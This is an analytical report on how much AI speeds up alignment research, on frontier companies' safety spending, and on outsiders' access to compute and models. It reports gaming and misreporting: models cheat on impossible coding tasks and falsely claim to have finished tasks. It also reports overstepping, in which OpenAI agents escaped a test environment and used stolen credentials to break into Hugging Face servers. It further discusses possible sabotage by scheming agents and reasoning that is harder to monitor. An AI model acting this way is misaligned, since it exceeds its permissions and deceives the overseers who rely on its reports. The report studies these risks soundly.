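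The experiment compared the chip time a model needed to match the best human attempt at a task with the chip time the expert had used. A model that needed 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of the model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. A laboratory with few chips could therefore get more from them by letting a model plan the experiments, at least on tasks like these.

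Among the leading models, this efficiency, meaning how little computing they need to reach a good answer, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result has doubled only every 14.6 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models on four of the tasks without a clear score, telling them that a hidden measure existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had the score, so the test also doesn't show how the models would compare with people who lacked it. But it suggests that much of the models' advantage may depend on knowing what to aim for.

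The best human researchers were also better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from chance. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, these researchers first repeated an experiment to measure how much its scores varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. An alignment researcher who makes this mistake could conclude that a training method had made a model safer when the difference was due to chance.

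None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a fundamentally new component, but neither did any of the human submissions, so a lack of invention did not put models at a disadvantage on these tasks. It could still matter in alignment research if aligning the most capable systems requires methods nobody has thought of yet.

Models did less well on everyday research work at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held them to the same standards as human work. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the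 standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score similarly on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Hong found that on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a particular problem for plans to have AI systems review each other's alignment research. The reviewers may approve work because it resembles their own.

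TASTE, a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, found a similar weakness in judgement about safety research. It contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and experienced safety researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better. Other researchers would agree with these judgements an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, since nobody had carried out the projects. Even so, a model that often disagrees with experts about which project is better would need close supervision if it directed a research programme.

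### What depends on having a score

The two Anthropic studies show that agents can do alignment research cheaply and productively when they can test an idea within hours and have a reliable score for whether it worked. Anthropic suggests that the number of attempts may make up for weaker judgement about which ideas are promising. An agent that tries 150 ideas does not have to know in advance which will succeed, but someone must be able to recognise the successful ones afterwards. Without a reliable score, people have to assess the results of all 150 attempts, and human checking again limits the pace of research.

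A score also has to measure the right thing. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or very rare, and that these failures may become dangerous only in more capable models. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test would take much longer than the half-hour training runs in their study. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

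People may therefore spend more time designing tests and less time proposing methods. Wen and colleagues already see designing evaluations as the main bottleneck. In the August study, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting a benchmark, and they expect to need new benchmarks as models improve. The low hourly price of an agent excludes this labour, so it overstates how much alignment research a budget would buy.

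For problems that do have a score, researchers outside the frontier companies can afford the work. Both teams published their code and used open-weight models for the main experiments, and a modest research grant could cover the $18,000. But the agents ran on Claude, which outside researchers can use only on Anthropic's terms. Nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated the tests on Claude Sonnet 4 or the unreleased version of Opus 4.8.

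### Whether success carries over to harder problems

Anthropic argues that progress on scorable problems could help with those that can't be scored, and chose weak-to-strong supervision partly for this reason. If agents discover a method that works across many subjects, people could use it to train AI systems on tasks where human feedback is unreliable, such as planning a research project. Those systems could then help judge alignment research that has no score. Wen and colleagues also argue that once agents take over well-defined problems, human researchers will have more time for vague and risky ones.

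The argument about human time is easier to accept because it doesn't require agents to have good judgement. But it holds only if companies keep their researchers working on alignment and the agents save more time than it takes to build tests and check for cheating.

A general training method would be hard to test on tasks where nobody knows the correct answers. Wen and colleagues could calculate the performance gap recovered only because they had the correct labels, which also showed that one method failed in coding and another had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Without such labels, a method could fail in the same way and the failure could go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar point about training agents on easy tasks in the hope that the skill transfers to difficult ones. Researchers cannot check whether the skill transferred if they cannot judge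 the difficult task. They would need either a better way of judging it or a theory that reliably predicts when skills transfer.

A separate objection is that people cannot trust unaligned AI systems to solve alignment. A scheming agent could do excellent work on scored problems, where poor work would be obvious, and sabotage research that is hard to check. Good results in the Anthropic studies would not rule this out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* treats sabotage as a serious risk but sets it aside, because it expects dangerous mistakes even from agents that are not scheming. It cites tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and others in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task 29% of the time. Neither result shows that a model had a hidden long-term goal, but a false report can mislead a safety team even without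 one.

This objection is much weaker where people control the test. If a hidden benchmark shows that a retrained model deceives users less often, the result can be useful even if the agent that found the method is untrustworthy. Researchers would still have to inspect the method and its training data for other effects, since the benchmark measures only one kind of behaviour. The objection is strongest where the agent's judgement replaces the test, for example when it decides which evidence matters or whether a new model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's proposal eventually depends on AI systems making such judgements.

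Researchers could study the disagreement using problems whose answers only some people know. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests having non-experts supervise agents on tasks that experts can mark reliably. It also proposes giving agents the records of a finished research project that was not in their training data, and checking whether they reach the right conclusions. If agents did well on many such tests, and non-experts could tell when the agents were wrong, researchers would have more reason to expect success on scored problems to carry over. Neither Anthropic study included such a test.

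## Company figures: research speed, spending and safety's share

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI speeds up their research, and Anthropic estimated how much of its research compute goes to safety. These figures cover whole research programmes rather than a few selected problems. But the companies choose what to measure, and most of what they publish covers either capability research or all research combined.

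### Research speed at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

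METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a computer or a language model can grade the result. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8.

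The uncertainty is wider than that range. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more closely than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 estimate misleading instead.

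METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with roughly four fifths of the present speed-up, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI.

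Few outsiders have seen as much of a frontier company's data as METR has, but METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Its staff disagreed on some points. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement for much of the conclusion.

METR found no shortage of compute or data that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers told METR of early signs that this could change soon. A doubling of speed does not show that progress can now sustain itself, which depends on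 how much each further gain in capability adds to research effort.

In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration under way. Anthropic publishes more about its research than most companies do, so this conclusion is a reason for caution about any company's unaudited figures.

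### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic published its own measure of automation in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of the work AI did.

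By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. The rise is too large to be a small error in the ratings. The percentages themselves are less certain, because Claude models rated Claude's contribution, and Hong found that models tend to prefer their own work to better work by people.

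In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

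Suppose a researcher gives agents ten three-hour tasks, and the agents' successes take none of the researcher's time while their failures save none. At the March success rate of 23%, the researcher would still do 77% of the work and could finish about 1.3 times as fast as without agents. At the October rate of 46%, the researcher would do 54% of the work and could finish about 1.85 times as fast, which is 85% faster rather than 46%. Time spent writing instructions and checking results would reduce both speedups, while failed attempts that produced something useful would raise them.

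Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI's September report found that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks as well as succeeding more often, which suggests that the success rate didn't rise simply because researchers had learned which tasks agents do well. The October rate may therefore understate how much the agents improved.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, because list prices normally include a profit. But even a small safety team would need a large budget to use AI this heavily.

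OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day a human researcher works, Kahn (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. If agent work were as valuable as human work, OpenAI would have four times as much research labour as its staff alone provide. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and equal weights on labour and compute, that would double research output. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than its measures of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Its staff still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a model.

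### Whether the speed-up reaches safety research

None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up safety research. METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much AI had contributed to that growth. OpenAI's November report has sections on agent use, researchers' time, code, experiments and capability scores, but none on safety research. Anthropic's automation measure covers model development tasks, which don't represent alignment research well.

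Some of the benefit almost certainly carries over to alignment research. Alignment researchers also write code, train models and watch for failed runs, and Chen and colleagues' agents did all of this productively when they had a score to work towards. OpenAI argues more generally that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. But METR's result applies to well-specified tasks, and METR warns that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. If alignment research involves more of this messier work, AI may speed it up less.

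If AI had doubled the output of capability research but not of alignment research, a company that gives 6% of its research compute to safety would have to raise that share to about 11% to restore the old ratio of alignment to capability output. Companies could find out whether AI has increased capability output more than alignment output by splitting data they already collect by type of team. OpenAI, for example, could publish separate success rates for the tasks that its safety and capability researchers give to agents.

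Anthropic's oversight figures are an indication of how scarce human attention may become. IT之家 reports that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of the company's agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person, so AI systems decide what happens to nearly all the rest. The system looks for dangerous behaviour and does not judge research results, so people would need more time to check those.

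### The budget from which safety takes its share

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three companies with enough public information. Its figures for Anthropic rely on press reports of the company's projections near the end of 2025, and Epoch calls them somewhat speculative. The figures for the Chinese companies Minimax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they went public in January 2026.

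| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, all of 2025 | Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | Included in "other" | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 2,900 | 86 | 48 |

Compute for research and training was the largest identifiable expense at all three companies, at 42% to 59% of the total. Minimax spent about three times as much on it as on its entire staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. If capability research uses most of the compute, a company can therefore employ many safety researchers and still spend only a small part of its research money on safety.

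Anthropic spent almost as much on research compute as it earned in revenue, and the Chinese companies spent several times their revenue on it. Investors were paying for much of the research, so research budgets can grow faster than sales while investors are optimistic. If investors lose confidence, those budgets could shrink even if sales keep rising.

Epoch also estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving customers. Final training runs used only about a tenth of the research compute, so safety researchers who want to run experiments compete mainly for the rest. The estimate does not split that remainder between safety and capability research, and OpenAI's spending has changed a great deal since 2024.

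Revenue is a rough guide to how fast budgets might be growing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early 2026 figures implied eightfold annual growth. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew. Growth at these rates is unlikely to last long, and revenue is only loosely connected to research spending while investors cover the gap between the two.

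A better source on the total is Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, submitted in October 2026 before the company sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the filing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where he discusses whether the company's safety culture, which he considers relatively strong, is strong enough. American accounting rules require a company to report its annual research and development spending, but not how much of it goes to safety research, so even complete accounts may not reveal safety's share.

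Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending between staff, data, experimental compute and AI agents among the biggest unknowns about AI progress, and they ask companies to publish it. Companies would also need to split these figures between safety and capability to show how much alignment research a larger budget buys.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic's September post is the clearest disclosure of a safety share by a frontier company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety accounted for about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. AI-driven research accounted for about 12%. The 12% figure is the closest public equivalent to the amount of compute AI agents use for research, which Cunningham and colleagues could not find two days earlier.

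There seem to be no comparable public figures for money or staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and no regular public reports of compute at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic's estimate covers a single week, so safety's share would have been lower than usual if a large training run was under way and higher if one had just ended. Anthropic also decided which jobs counted as safety.

Epoch's figures imply that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that was still true in July 2026, safety's 6% of research compute was about 3.6% of the company's total compute. Gan's baseline company devotes 5% of all its compute to safety, or about 9% of its research compute, so Anthropic's share is lower on both measures. Six per cent of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 would still have been worth about $250 million.

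Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not measure the company's whole effort on safety. The warning is reasonable, but including researchers' pay raises safety's share of spending less than one might expect. In a hypothetical example, a company spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on researchers' pay, and safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the pay. Safety then receives $380 million, which is only 9.5% of the research budget because the company spends three times as much on compute as on pay.

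A 6% share may be enough if safety researchers have all the chips they can use, and more compute would then achieve little. If they regularly wait for chips or choose smaller projects because they can't get enough, the same share is a shortage. Companies could help distinguish the two cases by publishing how long safety and capability teams wait for compute, or how many of their requests managers refuse.

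Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research and thinks it could help companies prove to one another that they had slowed down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a method in which each company would record every computing job, with its chip-hours, kind of work and user, then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else and publish the totals.

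Companies under pressure could disguise capability research as something else, and Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method would not stop them. They estimate that stricter auditing could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capability research, such as the fall from 66% to 20% of compute in their example, but it might not be enough to measure safety research, whose entire share could be about as large as the error.

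### OpenAI's superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work on superalignment, its name for aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run many copies of it. Team members also introduced the weak-to-strong approach that Wen and colleagues' agents later worked on.

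Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. A few days later, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI published no figures that would confirm or refute this.

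The promise was also vague. A fifth of the compute secured by July 2023 is a fixed amount, and OpenAI did not say whether the team would get it every year or spread over the four years. Even if the team got that amount every year, it would soon become a small share of a growing total. If the company's compute tripled each year, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while the share fell from 20% in 2023 to less than 7% a year later, about 2% after two years and 0.7% after three.

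This case is strong evidence that a public promise does not guarantee resources. It is weaker evidence about how much alignment research OpenAI did overall, because other teams also did such work and some superalignment researchers continued theirs elsewhere in the company. A more useful pledge would specify a share of current research compute, define what counts as alignment research and let an outsider check the records.

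### Counting publications

Without figures on resources, some people have counted publications. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's research blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications list. An AI model classified each post or paper by its title as safety, capability or something else. Finke estimated that safety's share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at DeepMind and clearly fallen at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety.

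Finke suggested that the last result may only mean that Anthropic publishes more about its products while doing as much safety research as before. A commenter pointed out that much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed, and Finke agreed that a new version should include it. The comparison between companies is weaker still, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs feature selected work, while DeepMind's list includes ordinary papers, many about science rather than frontier models.

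Another reply objected that publications are not a representative sample of companies' research, a problem that better data collection could not fix. Companies keep most of their research on frontier capabilities secret but often publish safety research. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the other 90, safety makes up 40% of its publications but 10% of its research. If the company later publishes only 2 of those 90, safety's share of publications rises to 80% even though its research has not changed.

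Finke expected companies to publish successful capability research after about six months, but the commenter replied that they rarely release results that improve frontier models. If so, a publication count is likely to overstate safety's share of research, and a trend in the count may only reflect a change in what a company is willing to reveal. The counts still show which safety topics a company works on and how much outsiders can learn from it.

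### Grades for safety practices

Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better guide. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, each received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

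Existential safety, the category closest to alignment research, had the lowest grades. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, monitoring and control of its AI systems, technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Like the superalignment case, this shows that companies revise voluntary commitments as circumstances change.

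The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One indicator in the index rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

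These objections affect the overall grades more than they affect specific findings, such as whether a company changed a written promise. A more basic limit is that the index grades practices rather than resources, so it cannot show whether safety's share is rising or falling. A company could earn a better grade by publishing more documents without moving any researchers or chips to safety, and a company that doubled its alignment research in secret would get little credit.

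### How far the share could fall

Budgets are growing so fast that safety's share would have to fall a long way before alignment research shrank. If the research budget grows by a factor of g and each dollar achieves as much as before, the share can fall to 1/g of its old value before safety research declines. The table starts from Anthropic's 6% and applies several growth rates. The revenue figures are stand-ins for research budgets.

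| Growth in one year | Basis | Share that keeps safety research constant | Fall in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for research inputs | 2.0% | 67% |
| 3.2-fold | Frontier companies' revenue, 2024 | 1.9% | 69% |
| 4.7-fold | Frontier companies' revenue, 2025 | 1.3% | 79% |
| 8-fold | Annual rate of revenue growth, early 2026 | 0.75% | 88% |

If chips and staff cost more, safety's share of the budget could not fall as far without shrinking safety research. If prices rose by half while the budget tripled, safety would need at least 3% of the budget, instead of 2%, to keep safety research constant. If AI also doubled what each dollar of safety research achieved, 1.5% would be enough.

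No published evidence suggests that any frontier company's safety share fell by two thirds or more in a single year, but the evidence is too thin to rule it out, because Anthropic has published one week of data and the others have published none. Alignment research inside frontier companies has therefore probably grown in absolute terms, though this conclusion depends much more on the growth in budgets than on data about the share.

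Safety's share of the budget can fall less if safety research must also keep up with faster capability research. Suppose the budget triples and capability research moves through each level of capability twice as fast, as METR's estimate suggests for well-specified tasks at Anthropic. A constant 6% share would then provide 1.5 times as much safety research per level. The share could fall to 4% before safety research per level dropped below its starting amount, compared with 2% if capability research had not sped up.

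Even 4% could be too low if alignment research gets harder as the easier ideas run out. In capability research, inputs have had to roughly triple each year to keep algorithmic efficiency growing at a steady rate. If alignment research has similar diminishing returns, a constant share of a tripling budget would keep alignment progress steady while capability progress doubled, and any fall in that share would slow alignment progress.

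## Who can do the research: access to models, information and computing power

Alignment research inside frontier companies has probably grown, but people outside them may still be unable to take part in it or check the results. A researcher at a university or a non-profit may lack chips, access to the models most worth studying, or knowledge of what the companies have already found. Each shortage needs its own remedy. A grant for computing time, for example, does little for a researcher who wants to look inside a model that its developer won't share.

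### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that Google owned the most. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The 29% that the five companies don't own would be equivalent to about 5 million H100s, but that includes the chips of smaller cloud companies, xAI and Chinese technology companies.

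Compute looks less concentrated when measured by data centre. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, have capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the top 60 are in China.

Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies. Anyone else can rent chips too, so the main obstacle for outside researchers is the price. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). If safety research still received about 3.6% of Anthropic's compute, the rough figure for July, its share would have been worth about $350 million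 in those three months.

An outside group with a $1 million grant could rent about 38 H100s for a year, assuming a price of $3 per chip-hour. Some researchers can also get time on public machines. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. That is 0.03% of the world total, and researchers in many fields share it. In 2024 the US government started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offered academics time on government computers and on services donated by companies. The world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a public cluster that stays the same size loses about 70% of its share every year.

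A tiny share of computing power can still be enough for many experiments. The automated researchers in Anthropic's August study needed one chip for about half an hour to test a training method on a small model. A cluster the size of Isambard-AI could run more than 250,000 such tests in a day. But it would be far too small to repeat a frontier company's training runs or to test how a method behaves as models approach frontier size.

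Use of compute may become more concentrated than ownership is now. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, argues that AI companies are becoming large data centre operators while chips and memory are in short supply. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Even with better chips, half of the new capacity can't by itself give them more than half of the total, so their share of new capacity would have to keep rising in 2028 for the prediction to come true.

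### What each kind of access allows

Companies also make nearly all the important models. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models Epoch AI identified in 2025, and academia produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. Epoch selects these models by hand and doesn't include every model, but a different selection would be unlikely to reverse so large a lead.

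Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without seeing its trained parameters, or weights. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release. Only four models came with open-source training code, and developers withheld the code for 80. Some models remain available only to their developers or selected partners.

Different alignment questions need different access. Take a model that sometimes cheats on its tasks.

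| Question | Access needed | Where outsiders can study it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model cheat? | API | Any released model |
| Does its written reasoning reveal a plan to cheat? | The full reasoning, not a summary | Open-weight models, and closed models by agreement |
| What happens inside the model when it cheats? | Weights or records of internal activity | Open-weight models, and closed models by agreement |
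| What in its training taught it to cheat? | Training data, code and earlier versions of the model | The few models whose developers publish all of these |
| Would different training have prevented this in a frontier model? | The ability to repeat part of its training | Only inside the company or with its help |

The first two questions may become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model does more of its reasoning internally, researchers who can read only its text will miss more of its misbehaviour. They would need to inspect its internal activity, which an ordinary API doesn't show.

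Outsiders also have no access to models that a company uses internally but has not released, so they can misjudge even the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

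### What companies disclose

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much AI developers reveal, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI finds the largest gaps in information about training data, compute and the effects of models after release. The 2025 edition added new questions and graded some companies for the first time, which may explain part of the fall. But other evidence also suggests that developers are revealing less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest models.

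Companies can instead show confidential information to an evaluator and let the evaluator publish conclusions. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic is the most ambitious example so far. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the company's unreleased models. METR decided its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report.

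Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their research.

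This is a reasonable safety argument, because a recipe for faster capability research could make the race more dangerous. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that lawmakers could see the full evidence without it having to be made public.

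METR's access did reveal uncertainty that the public record had obscured. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The numbers are close, but the public wording ruled out a possibility that the company took seriously in private. METR's correction appeared in November, nearly three months later.

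Anthropic has been more open about other risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the same August report's account of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. The review was light and based only on the internal report. Still, the contrast suggests that companies find it easier to share evidence about how a model misbehaves than about how quickly they can build the next one. Alignment researchers need both kinds of evidence to find problems and judge how long they have to solve them.

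### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

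OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers accuse the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

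OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. The researchers fear that the company's communications about the case have discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

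### How much outsiders can still do

Outside researchers still have more to work with than the compute figures suggest. Many alignment problems appear in small models as well as large ones, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, according to the Singapore Consensus. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters. The institute publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models, so researchers can study where a model's behaviour came from.

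Companies also publish some of their tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method, developed at Anthropic, for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. They released the code and an interactive demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, so anyone can now apply the method to a model that Anthropic doesn't control.

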